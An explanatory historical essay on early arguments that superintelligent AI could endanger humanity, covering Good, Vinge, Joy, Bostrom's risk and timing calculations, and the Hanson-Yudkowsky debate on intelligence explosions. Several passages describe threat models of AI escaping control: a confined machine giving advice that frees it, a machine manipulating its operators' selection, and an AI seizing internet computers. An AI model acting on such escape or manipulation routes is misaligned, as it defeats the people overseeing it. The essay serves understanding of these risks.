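# Early arguments that AI could endanger humanity: Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Armstrong and the AI race

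## Background: AI around 2000 and the people who worried about it

Around 2000, a handful of writers began to argue that artificial intelligence (AI) could one day end human history. They reasoned that engineers might eventually build a machine that thinks far better than any person. The machine would work towards whatever goal its builders gave it, and if they specified that goal badly, it could do enormous harm without any malice. People could not count on correcting the mistake afterwards, because the machine would foresee their attempts to stop it. If several teams were competing to build the machine first, each would also have a reason to skimp on precautions. No such machine existed, and in 2000 most people who worked with computers saw no sign that one soon would.

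The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field" (quoted in Burden (2023), *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*). A pocket calculator does not qualify, because it outperforms people only at arithmetic. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which machines design better machines, so that capability rises very fast. A final goal is what an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is what it wants only as a means to a final goal. Someone whose final goal is to see her sister may want a train ticket, but she no longer wants it if her sister comes to her.

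### What machines could do

Computers of the late 1990s excelled at some narrow tasks. IBM's chess machine Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and software "bots" searched the web and negotiated for their owners. But in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, Brown and Duguid (2000), the chief scientist of Xerox and a social researcher at Berkeley, judged computer science about as far as ever from a machine with the learning ability, language, common sense or social skills of a five-year-old. They wrote that talking machines worked by avoiding the full complexity of human language, and that robots could not learn in any significant way, which had apparently led Toyota to consider putting people back on many of its production lines. In organism.earth's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100*, the transcript of a Stanford debate from the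 same spring, a speaker recalls that mobile robots had sold poorly and had needed markers on the walls or special programming for each route, plus a specialist to install them.

Most researchers therefore expected human-level AI only in the distant future, if ever. Nobody had a promising method for building it. Neural networks, the brain-inspired programs behind today's systems, had existed for decades, but Burden recounts that the hardware to scale them up arrived only around 2012. Sceptics doubted that faster chips alone would be enough. Michael Dertouzos, who ran MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, wrote that faster chips would not necessarily "get smarter". The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) quoted this line in *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos* to dispute it.

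Researchers disagreed about how much computing power a thinking machine would need. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, described a 1992 workshop on building one. A minority of participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain's power. The majority expected hardware to match the brain in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed, in which case existing computers might be too weak by a factor of ten billion. Earlier forecasts had been wrong. For example, the British statistician I. J. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, had guessed that machines able to redesign themselves would arrive in 1978.

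These reasons all concern when someone would build a human-level machine. The worried minority asked whether such a machine would be safe once built, and none of these reasons suggest that it would be.

### Good, Vinge and Joy

Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the worry back to the novelist Samuel Butler in 1863, and quotes the computing pioneer Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected machines to take control at some stage. Later authors inherited their version from Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opened by claiming that human survival depended on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, which he defined as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued,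 the machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would thus be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

People who quote the passage usually drop that condition, as Gizmodo points out, though most of the difficulty lies in meeting it. Good expected the machine itself to provide the means of controlling it, which helps only if the machine is already cooperative. In a 1959 text that Muehlhauser excerpts, he wrote that the outcome might be utopia or extermination, and that the important thing was to give machines the aim of serving human beings. By 1970 he had worked out why an off switch would not be enough. The machine could recommend its own operators, propose good pay for them, select older men with no fear of losing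 their jobs, and later replace them with robots. Good concluded that people had to watch the machine's "motivation", as they do with politicians. He left largely open how to give a machine the right motivation.

In an essay for a March 1993 symposium co-sponsored by NASA, Vinge turned Good's remark into a forecast with dates. He used "the Singularity" for the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, after which existing models of the world would stop working, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it might come through AI, through computer networks that "wake up", through close links between people and computers, or through biology. His main evidence was the steady improvement of hardware. He also said that if he was wrong, hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s and no runaway growth in intelligence would follow.

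Vinge then considered the obvious safeguards and rejected them. He argued that confinement would fail because a machine thinking a million times faster than its keepers would have more than a century of thought for every hour of theirs, ample time to devise helpful advice that would incidentally set it free. Strict built-in rules would fail because they would make the machine less able than an unrestricted version, and human competition would favour the unrestricted one. Competition would also defeat bans, because each advance in automation brings so much economic and military advantage that a law against it only ensures that someone else gets it first. (Muehlhauser found much the same argument about rival nations in a 1966 text by Cade.) Vinge thought human extinction was one possible result, and perhaps not the scariest. He argued each point by analogy, in a few sentences. He did not ask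 how much caution a competitor would give up, or under what conditions, and a published mathematical model of that question did not appear for another twenty years.

The subject reached a wide public in April 2000, when *Wired* magazine printed a long warning by Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) grouped robotics with genetic engineering and nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at molecular scale, because the products of all three might copy themselves, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Joy admitted that he had never felt he was making an intelligent machine when he designed software and processors. He changed his mind because of the prospect that computers by 2030 would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which he thought could make an intelligent robot possible.

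Joy proposed "relinquishment", meaning that people should stop developing the most dangerous technologies and limit the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His model was the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons, though he conceded that verification would be harder for technologies with so many commercial uses. He called an arms race in these technologies "perhaps the greatest risk", because such a race is very hard to end once it begins. In his account, robots threaten people by multiplying, outcompeting them for resources or making them dependent. He said little about what final goals such machines would have, and Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI, would build their case on that question.

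Joy's article started a dispute that lasted months. That April he took part in the Stanford debate. Foresight Institute's *Controversial "Spiritual Robots" Debate now Online* lists Kurzweil, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter among the other speakers. Karin (2000), who directed an American supercomputing partnership, was still writing about the "buzz" in July. Raj Reddy, founder of the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, expected none of the predictions to come true. He explained in Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia* that he did not see society investing billions of dollars in robots that exceed human capabilities, a forecast more about budgets than about what is possible. Kurzweil also rejected relinquishment, though he shared Joy's concern about self-replicating technologies.

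Brown and Duguid had a better objection, which was that Joy looked at technology and left out people. Forecasters in the 1950s had promised a small nuclear generator in every home, but protest, regulation, accidents and treaties then drastically slowed the industry. Consumer boycotts were doing something similar to genetically modified food at the time. Brown and Duguid also complained that futurists tend to count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", as if every step after the first were trivial. This is a fair complaint about several of Joy's leaps. But in the nuclear example, society had time to see the accidents, survive them and react. Vinge expected the decisive event to surprise perhaps even the researchers involved, and if he was right, there might be no time to react. Whether society could slow AI in the same way therefore depends a good deal on how fast machines could improve.

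Established scientists mostly avoided these claims. The astronomer Martin Rees, in *Our Final Century* (2003), placed Vinge and Kurzweil at or beyond the edge of the "visionary fringe". Burden calls this scepticism perfectly reasonable, since no formal framework or observations yet supported the claims.

### The four authors

Most of the people who tried to supply the framework came from outside AI engineering. An early meeting place was the Extropians mailing list, an online forum about future technology. According to Muehlhauser, its members proposed many ideas that Bostrom and Yudkowsky later developed in public. In September 1998 members debated the Singularity with Vinge, and the selected posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) include two from Yudkowsky, who was then nineteen.

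Nick Bostrom, a Swede born in 1973, studied philosophy, physics and computational neuroscience. He wrote *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) while a student at the London School of Economics, where he received his doctorate in 2000. In 2005 he founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, born in 1979, attended neither high school nor university. In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which at first intended to build a superintelligence itself. His first long text on making such a machine safe was *Creating Friendly AI* (2001).

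Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman joined the discussion some years later. Armstrong earned a doctorate in mathematics at Oxford and became a research fellow at Bostrom's institute. His essay *Chaining God* (2007) considers how people might keep trusting a series of increasingly intelligent machines.

Shulman studied philosophy at Harvard and then law at New York University. He worked with Yudkowsky's institute, and *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, lists him as a visiting fellow there. His first relevant texts are conference papers from 2009, one of them written with Armstrong on arms control.

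### Main texts, 1998 to 2016

The AI race argument developed late. Parts of it appear in several texts of the 2000s, and Shulman and Armstrong began to combine them in 2009. The formal race model dates from 2013, and its journal version from 2016.

- 1998: Bostrom, *How Long Before Superintelligence?*
- 2000: Joy, *Why the future doesn't need us*
- 2001: Yudkowsky, *Creating Friendly AI*
- 2002: Bostrom, *Existential Risks*
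- 2003: Bostrom, *Astronomical Waste* and *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*
- 2004: Yudkowsky, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*
- 2008: Yudkowsky, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*; Stephen Omohundro, *The Basic AI Drives*
- 2009: Shulman and Armstrong, *Arms Control and Intelligence Explosions* (conference paper)
- 2012: Bostrom, *The Superintelligent Will*
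- 2013: Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, *Racing to the Precipice* (technical report with the formal race model)
- 2014: Bostrom, *Superintelligence* (book)
- 2016: Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, *Racing to the Precipice* (version in the journal *AI & Society*)

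## Why Bostrom ranked survival above speed

Joy had warned about intelligent robots alongside engineered germs and self-copying nanomachines. Anyone who took all three dangers seriously still had to decide which to prioritize and how much progress to give up to avoid them. Bostrom, who had discussed the subject with Joy, worked on both questions.

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted dangers by scope (how many people a disaster affects) and intensity (how badly it affects each of them). Scope can be personal, local or global. A disaster is endurable if its victims can recover or cope, and terminal if it kills them or permanently cripples their lives. In Bostrom's examples, car theft is personal and endurable, a fatal crash is personal and terminal, genocide is local and terminal, and thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. He called a risk existential if it was both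 global and terminal, so that a bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

The second half of that definition covers disasters that leave billions of people alive but unable ever to recover. The definition excludes a world war fought with conventional weapons or a Nazi-style empire lasting a decade. Bostrom classed these as endurable, though he added that endurable does not mean acceptable.

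He also counted a risk as real if the people who had to decide could not rule it out. Before the first atomic test, some of the people involved worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know this was impossible, but Bostrom still called the test the first man-made existential risk because nobody was certain at the time.

### Four classes, and where superintelligence stands

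Bostrom divided existential risks into four classes and took two of their names from T. S. Eliot's lines about how the world ends. He used "posthumanity" to mean a society of beings who live much longer than people do now and have much greater mental and physical capacities.

- Bangs: intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster, whether by accident or on purpose.
- Crunches: human life goes on but never reaches posthumanity, for instance because civilisation collapses and the survivors lack the easily mined coal and oil to rebuild it.
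- Shrieks: some form of posthumanity arrives, but it realises only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable.
- Whimpers: a posthuman civilisation arises and then gradually and irrevocably loses the things people value.

Bostrom listed eleven bangs, roughly from most to least probable. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first and nuclear war second. The third was that people live in a computer simulation and somebody shuts it down. "Badly programmed superintelligence" came fourth, and his example was a machine that turns the solar system into a calculator to solve a mathematical problem. An engineered virus ranked lower, and asteroids and runaway global warming were at the bottom. He presented the order as his own estimate and a basis for discussion, and gave no calculation for it.

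Bostrom worried about superintelligence more than its fourth place suggests, because he also listed it among the shrieks, which he thought had substantial probability. A machine with faulty goals might take over without killing everyone. A small group might control the first superintelligence and impose its own values on the world. Or an "upload", a human mind copied from a brain into a computer, might improve itself until nobody could compete with it, and then stop others from doing the same. But he thought a war between people and robots of roughly human ability, as in popular films, was extremely unlikely.

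Bostrom also saw superintelligence as a possible rescue. One of the paper's whimpers is an evolutionary process in which digital minds copy themselves quickly and compete for resources, so that those who spend anything on play or other unproductive pursuits lose out. He thought preventing this might require a singleton, a single top-level decision-making body able to prevent any rival to its power. He wrote that it could be a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence.

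Bostrom said that, in his subjective opinion, any estimate below 25 per cent for all existential risks together would be misguided. He looked for indirect evidence, such as the absence of any sign of alien civilisations, which might mean that most of them destroy themselves. But he conceded that the obstacle to such civilisations might equally lie in the distant past, in some very improbable step in the evolution of life. Given the stakes, he thought even a probability of about 1 per cent would be enough to take the subject seriously.

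### Why ordinary caution would not be enough

People learned to live with cars, epidemics and dangerous animals by trial and error, changing their habits after accidents. Nobody can learn from their own extinction this way, so Bostrom argued that people must foresee existential dangers and pay for prevention before anything has gone wrong.

The point applies less to dangers that also occur on a smaller scale. Bostrom noted that small meteor strikes help scientists estimate the chance of a large one. People might likewise learn from a badly designed but weak AI, if capability rises slowly enough for them to encounter weak versions first.

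He also argued that neither evolution nor culture has prepared people for such risks. Human fear, moral norms and national security policies all developed in response to disasters that somebody survived, so people may feel too little alarm at an unprecedented danger.

His third reason is economic. Reducing the risk of extinction is a global public good because it protects everyone on Earth, including people who paid nothing. Markets tend to supply too little of such goods because each beneficiary can leave the expense to others, and governments face the same temptation. Bostrom therefore thought that countermeasures would often have to be international, and that national sovereignty was no excuse for neglecting them.

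Finally, extinction would deprive future generations of their lives as well as killing people already alive. How much this adds depends on how much weight one gives to benefits far in the future. The other three reasons hold for almost anyone who would rather not die, but this one depends on an ethical view, and Bostrom's later argument about speed relies on it.

### What he recommended

Bostrom wanted more research on existential risks and complained that scholars had written more about the dung fly. He thought a million dollars would make a vast difference to the field but very little to world peace. He also proposed an international framework for sharing the costs of prevention, and some cheap measures such as tracking asteroids and having outsiders review hazardous physics experiments in advance.

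Bostrom's harshest recommendation was to keep pre-emptive force available as a last resort. He imagined that a laboratory had just developed advanced nanotechnology, that dangerous replicators would be much easier to build than defences, and that some country refused regulation. If persuasion and pressure failed, he wrote, other states would have to use force or threaten it, though no more than necessary, and might owe the population compensation. He thought democracies should debate this in advance, because waiting for a visible demonstration of the danger could be fatal. His argument depends on accurate forecasts, and his own overall estimate shows how rough such forecasts were.

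For most technologies he recommended something milder, which he named differential technological development: delaying dangerous technologies and hastening beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the others. Joy wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous work altogether. Bostrom doubted that anyone could stop a feasible technology with large commercial value, and for a machine that copies itself in the wild, a single breach of the ban might be one too many. But governments and funders can influence the order in which technologies arrive. They can pay for vaccines and sensors while holding back biological weapons, or make sure that defences against nanomachines are in place before many countries can build the offensive kind. (He also worried about arms races in nanotechnology.)

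Bostrom put superintelligence on the list of technologies to hasten. He granted that it had its own dangers, but said people would have to face them at some point anyway. He argued that if superintelligence came early, it could advise on policy and shorten the dangerous period between the first nanoweapons and adequate defences. Nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer, except possibly by making uploading easier. Bostrom did not ask here whether extra years of work might make superintelligence itself less dangerous, a question he took up later.

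Bostrom summed up the ethics in a rule of thumb called Maxipok, which says to maximise the probability of an okay outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. He distinguished this from the rule of choosing the act with the best worst case. Nobody can reduce the chance of extinction to zero, so the worst case is always extinction, and someone who followed that rule consistently would enjoy the present and ignore the future.

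### What a delay costs

Maxipok puts survival first without showing that survival outweighs everything lost through caution. Bostrom (2003) tried to measure that loss the following year in *Astronomical Waste*, which begins with what looks like an argument for haste.

Bostrom assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains about 10¹³ stars (a 1 followed by thirteen zeros). He supposed that, with advanced technology, the resources around each star could power computers performing 10⁴² operations a second. Simulating a human brain would take perhaps 10¹⁷. Multiplying the first two figures and dividing by the third gives about 10³⁸ simulated human lives per century, or roughly 10²⁹ potential lives lost for every second that settlement of the supercluster is delayed. For readers who doubt that a simulation could be a person, he also counted only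 biological humans, at ten billion per star, and still found a loss of more than ten trillion potential lives a second.

On these figures, bringing space settlement forward by one second does more good than almost any charity. But Bostrom pointed out that the calculation ignores the chance that settlement never happens. Human choices can delay technology by years or decades, which is very little compared with the billions of years that galaxies last. He concluded that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

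Suppose humanity has a probability p of surviving and, if it survives, will have one billion equally good years ahead.

- Expected good years: p × 1,000,000,000.
- Gain from raising p by one percentage point: 0.01 × 1,000,000,000 = 10,000,000 years.
- Loss from a delay of d years: about p × d years, since the delay costs nothing if humanity dies out anyway.

The safety measure is worth a delay of 10 million years if survival is otherwise nearly certain, and almost 20 million if p is one half. Speeding things up by ten years would justify an added extinction risk of no more than about one in a hundred million. Bostrom concluded that for a standard utilitarian, who wants the largest total well-being, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

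The enormous number of lives per second doesn't affect this comparison, because it multiplies both the gain from safety and the loss from delay. The result depends on the length of the future. If humanity had only 10,000 good years ahead, one percentage point would be worth about a century of delay. The same would be true if people escaped one danger but then faced another with a one in 10,000 chance each year of killing them all, since their expected future would again be about 10,000 years.

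Discounting the future changes the result even more. If each year counts 1 per cent less than the year before, one percentage point of safety is worth only a year or two of delay. Bostrom remarked that utilitarians usually reject such discounting in ethics, and that delay would still mean a very large loss even with some discounting. That is true, but the figure of 10 million years holds only without discounting.

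Bostrom coined "astronomical waste" for the loss caused by delay, the smaller of the two losses he compared. Later writers often use the term for the loss that extinction would cause, according to the reference entry *Astronomical waste*.

### The objection from people alive now

Counting possible people in this way is controversial because it treats the failure to bring a happy person into existence as a loss, although nobody exists to suffer it. Many people instead hold what philosophers call a person-affecting view, that morality concerns those who exist or will exist anyway. But almost anything people do now will change who meets whom and therefore who is born, as Bostrom explained in a footnote. The person-affecting view thus has the awkward consequence that people living in a future ruined by present choices could not complain that they were worse off, because without those choices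 they would never have existed.

Bostrom had recognized in 2002 that the person-affecting view counts heavily against delay. If a good future has to include most of the people now alive, he wrote, then even a smooth transition to posthumanity eighty years later would be a major existential risk, since nearly all of them would die first. He added in a footnote that, on this view, the 150,000 deaths a day would be part of an ongoing disaster. He called the underlying ethical problem profound and left it unresolved.

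In 2003 Bostrom argued that if nobody now alive could live to enjoy the technology of the far future, extinction would take some forty years of life from each of about six billion people. He placed this loss in the same broad range as world poverty or disease, so preventing it would be very important but would not override everything else. But he thought it overconfident to put the chance that some living people would benefit below 1 per cent, given how badly people forecast technology. Once that chance is included, present people have a great deal to gain from speed, and must weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe. He made the same point in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The reading-group notes *Superintelligence 27* summarise him as saying that the person-affecting perspective "favors speed".

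### The 2026 calculation

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, quantified that side of the argument. He wrote partly in answer to Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares, who had called for a worldwide ban on advanced AI. Others had compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette, but Bostrom compared it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, since about 170,000 people already die every day.

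Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive now have about 40 years left on average. He assumed that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true when x is below about 97 per cent.

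The threshold is this high almost entirely because the model assumes a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the threshold would fall to 33 per cent. The model also treats a 1-in-35 chance of living 1,400 years as equal to a certain 40 years, and few people would accept that trade.

Bostrom then let people wait while researchers made the machine safer. Some of the best waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, before any discounting, are:

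| Yearly fall in the risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | none | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The percentages in the first column are proportions of the remaining risk. Waiting makes sense as long as another year removes more risk from the launch than it adds through ordinary deaths. About one person in forty dies each year in the model. With a 20 per cent risk that falls by a tenth each year, the first year of waiting removes about two percentage points, which barely offsets the added deaths, so the best delay is only eight months. If the initial risk is 50 per cent, the best time to launch is when it has fallen to about 19 per cent.

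A total utilitarian using the same model would wait about 160 years instead of eight months. Bostrom did not publish this calculation, but it follows from his assumptions. With a billion good years at stake, each year of waiting loses only about a billionth of the future, so waiting is worthwhile until the risk, which starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, is down to roughly one in a hundred million.

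That figure assumes that nothing else threatens humanity. If other dangers had a one in a thousand chance of ending humanity each year, and superintelligence would remove them, the best wait would fall to about 29 years. Such dangers are why Bostrom, writing in 2002, wanted superintelligence to come early. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighed the same two kinds of risk and was surprised how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent. He also found that selfish actors should accept more risk.

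The choice of whom to count therefore matters more than most of the technical assumptions, though some of those matter too. For example, with no safety progress and a 50 per cent risk, the best course in Bostrom's basic model is to launch at once, but it changes to never launching when he discounts future years by 3 per cent.

His more elaborate models deal with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he leaves undefined but which roughly means AI with human-level ability in all areas. He expected safety work to speed up once researchers have the system itself to study. In one scenario, AGI is five years away, and the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year until then. The best plan is to pause for about nine months after AGI arrives. If planners can also control the speed of development, the best plan is what Bostrom called "swift to harbor, slow to berth": reach AGI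 as fast as possible, pause, and launch about 1.3 years from now.

Bostrom added that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and he listed many ways a pause could backfire. It might come too early and discredit later pauses, drive the work into secret military programmes, or become a permanent ban. He preferred a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions, but noted that current leads are a few months at most.

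In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom read *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a case for accelerationism, the view that developers should build powerful AI as fast as they can, and called that position abhorrent in present circumstances. A critic in the discussion of the paper predicted that people would quote its surgery comparison and forget the caveats. A commenter who appears to be Bostrom replied that he would not call the person-affecting stance correct or endorse it all things considered, but that it may form one part of a more plausible view.

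Bostrom's position has changed less than the 97 per cent figure might lead readers to think. In 2003 he had already told readers with a person-affecting view to value speed, and he still cites that paper for the claim that very long delays can be right if future generations count. But his emphasis has clearly changed. His main conclusion in 2003 was about the safety of the whole future, and he discussed living people in the final section. The 2026 paper is about living people, and he says in the preface that the planned analysis of existential risk "might never get done". For readers who count future generations, the new paper does not answer his old argument.

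Even for people now alive, the recommended late pause helps only if developers have months to pause. Bostrom assumed that researchers could keep a finished system under control while they studied it, and that the risk would fall at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first few months. If such a system could redesign itself beyond anyone's control within days, there would be almost no time to pause.

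## How fast a machine might improve itself

Whether developers would have time to pause depends largely on whether Good was right that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines. He skipped several steps in his argument, and most of the later dispute has been about those steps.

### The argument step by step

Written out in full, the argument has six premises.

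1. People will build a machine that does AI research as well as the best human researchers.
2. That machine, or many copies of it, will use this ability to build more capable machines.
3. Each improvement adds enough research ability to make up for the next one being harder to find.
4. Each round is quick, because the work does not have to wait long for new chips, slow experiments or human approval.
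5. The improvements continue far past the human level before they reach a limit.
6. People's ability to supervise the machines grows much more slowly.

If all six are true, people will end up living alongside machines far beyond their control, perhaps with little warning. The argument does not address what goals the machines would have, so it does not by itself show that they would do harm.

The hardest step to establish is that each improvement makes the next one possible. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who called this the "proportionality thesis". It holds that if a system becomes more intelligent by some amount, the systems it can design become more intelligent by the same amount. This isn't guaranteed, since a chemist twice as able as her predecessors may still find that they have already made all the easy discoveries.

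In 2010 Yudkowsky and colleagues described two opposing effects on the speed of AI progress. Better AI makes further research easier, but researchers use up the easiest improvements early. They still expected a fast rise. They thought software was holding AI back more than hardware, so there might be plenty of spare computers to run many fast copies of the right program once somebody wrote it. They also pointed out that humans are only the first species able to build a technological civilisation, and possibly the least intelligent one that could, so they saw no reason to expect progress to stop near the human level.

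### The growth equation

A simple equation shows how much depends on the balance between these pressures:

dI/dt = k·I^a

Here I is the machine's intelligence, or more narrowly its ability to do AI research, and dI/dt is how fast it rises. The constant k sets the overall pace. The exponent a measures how strongly present ability affects the rate of further progress, after allowing for the work getting harder.

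- If a is below 1, the machine keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last.
- If a equals 1, every doubling takes the same time, as with money at a fixed rate of interest.
- If a is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the equation reaches infinity at a definite date.

Suppose the first doubling takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The total is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … years, which never exceeds four. This is the case a = 2. When I doubles, I² quadruples, so the machine improves four times as fast and has only twice as far to go to the next doubling. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1−a) times as long as the one before, which gives these results when the first takes two years:

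| a | Second doubling | Ten doublings (about a thousandfold) | Endless doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.8 years | 150 years | no end date |
| 1 | 2 years | 20 years | no end date |
| 1.1 | 1.9 years | 15 years | 30 years |
| 1.5 | 1.4 years | 6.6 years | 6.8 years |
| 2 | 1 year | just under 4 years | 4 years |

If the exponent a is only slightly above 1, growth speeds up gradually at first, and someone watching the first few doublings could hardly tell 1.1 from 1. No real machine would become infinitely capable, because chips, energy or the laws of physics would stop it first, so a has to fall at some point. The dispute is about how capable a machine becomes before that happens.

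Intelligence also has no natural unit, so the value of a in the equation depends on the scale used to measure I. If a researcher replaces I with its logarithm, for example, steady exponential growth becomes linear. An estimate of a therefore means little without an exact definition of I.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2008

In late 2008 Yudkowsky debated the intelligence explosion with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, in a long series of blog posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. ("Foom" is their slang for a very sudden rise.) They disagreed about how fast the gains would come, and even more about where. Yudkowsky thought one project could get far ahead of the rest of the world, while Hanson expected the gains to spread across an economy.

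Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that are good for improving one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself until it can suddenly dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. He wrote that tools have always helped people make better tools, and that such bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly. He counted at most three in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

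Hanson's real-world example was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team showed a thousand professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Yet the team did not become radically productive, even at improving its own tools. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson doubted that a few more key insights would have helped, because most tools also need thousands of small ones, which usually accumulate from a large community of builders and users.

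He then listed conditions that decide how far the best competitor pulls ahead of the others. The gap tends to be wide when quality depends on a few crucial choices and when earlier wins make later ones easier. It is narrower when firms need one another's inputs, share standards or cannot keep their methods secret. Hanson noted that one form of life seems to have eliminated every other on Earth, whereas farming and industry left much smaller gaps between winners and losers. He put this down mainly to leakier information and thought it boded well. (Later in the debate he also warned against treating technology as total war.)

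Yudkowsky accepted these conditions and added "recursivity", which is how quickly a competitor's output becomes a resource for it or changes its own structure. A better computer mouse makes an engineer's work easier but doesn't change the engineer's brain, while a machine that improves its own design becomes a better designer. He thought this explained why human brains took over the world but Douglas Engelbart, who invented the mouse, did not. He considered the evolution of animal and human brains a better comparison than farming, which he thought set too low a standard. He also suggested that one AI might seize poorly defended computers across the internet and then defend them against other AIs.

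In 2013, Yudkowsky drew his evidence about brains from the evolution of human ancestors. Going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so large gains in ability did not seem to require exponentially more natural selection. All later human progress, from farming to computers, came from people who could not enlarge or speed up their own brains. A machine could do the equivalent, so he expected it to improve much faster than humans had.

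Hanson and Yudkowsky both argued from history, and both had incomplete evidence. Hanson's examples include no case in which the researcher itself was being improved. Yudkowsky had only one successful lineage, and a step that was easy for natural selection to produce might still be hard for engineers. He called his summary "incredibly oversimplified" and worked through a longer version.

Hanson indicated that one clear case of a small team suddenly gaining power through tools that rapidly improved one another would damage his argument, and said he could not recall any. Yudkowsky offered no comparable test in his opening replies, but in 2013 he proposed that each side write down its assumed returns on investment precisely enough for historical evidence to rule some of them out.

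### Returns on reinvested thought

In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky largely tried to define that problem properly. He asked what happens when an AI uses its thinking to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, and then uses the extra thinking to do the same again. He called the gains "returns on cognitive reinvestment".

Yudkowsky explained the idea with the first nuclear reactor, which the physicist Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in December 1942. The reaction would grow if each neutron gave rise to more than one other on average, and die away if it gave rise to fewer. In Fermi's pile the average reached 1.0006, and output doubled every two minutes until he shut it down. It grew that slowly only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came out after a delay. Without them the average would have been 0.9946. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to bring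 it to 1.0006, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi could safely pull out the control rod because he understood neutrons well enough to calculate all this in advance. Yudkowsky said that nobody understood thinking machines that well, though he said he was not arguing that AI must resemble uranium.

He then described three possible outcomes. In an "intelligence fizzle", ability rises only with the logarithm of the effort. With base-10 logarithms, a million units of work might yield six units of improvement, and putting those six back in would raise the total only to about 6.000003. In that case, even an AI as clever as a great mathematician might not be worth its cost.

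In an "intelligence combustion", AI joins an economy that already grows by reinvesting its gains, and each machine contributes only a small part of the growth. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, though Hanson had not confirmed it. The outcome is mild only by comparison, since Hanson had predicted that the world economy would double every one to twelve months.

In an "intelligence explosion", the first system with good enough returns rewrites its software, or buys or steals far more hardware, without waiting for new chip factories. By the time the easy gains run out, it is clever enough to design molecular machinery and build its own infrastructure. Yudkowsky's own view was closest to this, but his case for the later steps is weaker than his case for the early ones. Human evolution may suggest that intelligence yields good returns, but it provides little evidence about how quickly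 a machine could get proteins, factories or processors made.

### AI research with AI, as of late 2026

For years nobody could test much of this, because machines did hardly any AI research. They now do a good deal. *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a test that asks an AI system to reproduce a published paper's results using its code and data. Systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and were close to the maximum score fifteen months later. Reproducing research is easier than doing it, but companies' own records also suggest that AI systems are getting better at research.

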